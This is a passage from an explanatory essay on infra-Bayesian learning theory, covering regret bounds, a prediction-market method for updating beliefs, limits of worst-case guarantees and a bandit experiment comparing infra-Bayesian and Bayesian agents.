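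The upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart. The table gives their values for a million rounds, ignoring constants and the regret due to estimation.

| How the coefficient shrinks with ε | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | √T = 1,000 | none from this theorem |
| √ε | T^(3/4) ≈ 31,600 | √T = 1,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) = 100,000 | T^(3/4) ≈ 31,600 |

The bounds do at least show when a learner can keep regret to order T^q for some q less than 1. No learner can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The algorithm does if the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T.

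For MDPs in which nature chooses from a set at every step, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order H√(S³AT) for episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, improving on the T^(2/3) rate of Tian and colleagues. With ten states, five actions and rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only after about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a √T rate.

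### Updating beliefs through a betting market

The estimates in step 1 come from a method similar to weighting experts. It simulates a prediction market in which each model is a bettor whose wealth corresponds to an expert's weight. The estimate is the market's forecast, which the method chooses so that the bettors' total wealth never grows, whatever the outcome.

Each bettor backs the member of its set that is closest to the market's forecast. If that member gave the outcome a probability of q and the market gave it m, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

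√(q/m) + d, where d = 1 − Σ √(qm) over all possible outcomes.

Bayes' rule would use q/m instead. The term d is the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts, and it makes the bet exactly fair if the market's forecast is right.

Suppose a model allows any probability of heads from 0.6 up, and the market's forecast is 0.5. The bettor bets according to 0.6, the allowed probability closest to the forecast, and its wealth rises by 10% on heads and falls by 10% on tails. If the true probability is 0.6 or more, its wealth tends to grow. Once the market's forecast reaches 0.6, the model allows the forecast itself, so the bettor no longer gains or loses, and the model doesn't lose credibility for leaving the exact probability open.

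The error bound follows from the limit on total wealth, as in the proofs for Hedge and the aggregating algorithm. A true model gains wealth whenever the forecast is far from its set, but its wealth can't exceed the total. With N models, the forecasts' total squared distance from the true model's set is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 models and δ = 1%, this bound is 12.2, however long the game lasts.

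Accuracy in this sense isn't enough for good decisions. Appel and Kosoy consider a true model in which an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the estimate is always 0.9, the estimate agrees with the model but is too high. They therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when rewards fall short of the forecasts. This limits the total overestimate to order √T, or about 4,700 over a million rounds with δ = 1%.

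Updating a set of environments is harder when the learner must follow one plan over many steps. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the learner sees a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails". In environment 1, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In environment 2, if the coin lands tails, the learner earns ½ whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, the learner earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

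The best plan without randomising is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which earns at least 0.5 on average, while matching the coin could earn as little as 0.25. But if the learner sees heads and then considers only what can still happen, each answer could earn 0, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". Infra-Bayesian updating solves this by recording, for each environment, the reward the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

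### What the guarantee permits

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". One of its examples uses a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No finite-state machine produces this sequence, so a learner can have low regret in every finite-state environment and still take the wrong action forever on this sequence.

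A learner whose hypotheses are sets of environments has some protection against taking wrong actions. Suppose each wrong action adds a loss of 1, and each 1 in the sequence adds a loss of 10 whatever the learner does. One simple hypothesis is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0. In the worst case, the other two-thirds of the positions all hold 1s, which gives a loss of 6.67 a round. In the true sequence, about 61% of positions hold 1s, which gives a loss of 6.08 a round. The learner's average loss must stay close to 6.67 or below, so it can't always take the wrong action, but it can do so in up to 59% of rounds. Adding the multiples of 25 to the hypothesis lowers this to 32%.

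The guarantee covers only the total, so a learner who has had unexplained good luck can make mistakes without violating it. The essay illustrates this with a person who has learned that a hot stove burns. One day the sun comes out and the person finds a coin, and none of their hypotheses explains either event. They are now doing better than the guarantee requires, so it no longer rules out touching the stove.

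One suggested repair is to add the hypothesis that everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss. The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. A world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would violate the hypothesis for any fixed period. Averaging over the agent's whole life would require hypotheses that refer to the length of that life. One could be that the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, and testing that would take half a life.

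Planning for the worst also reduces reward when the world is mostly safe. Aryal and colleagues tested agents that chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes loses 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
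|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In a safe world, each choice of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means choosing it 99 times. The Bayesian agent with the right prior did at least as well on median regret in both settings. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is protection against a badly wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues tested only small problems without states, and they acknowledge that the infra-Bayesian agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

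The arm that brings a loss in this test isn't a trap, because the agent can choose again in the next round. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of real traps. A single environment is a set with one member, so the two-door example rules out low regret here as well. The most general positive result in the essay covers environments with finitely many hidden states, in which the learner can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does. Kosoy told AXRP that learning-theory guarantees usually assume reversible environments, and that how to deal with irreversible actions is "a different question".
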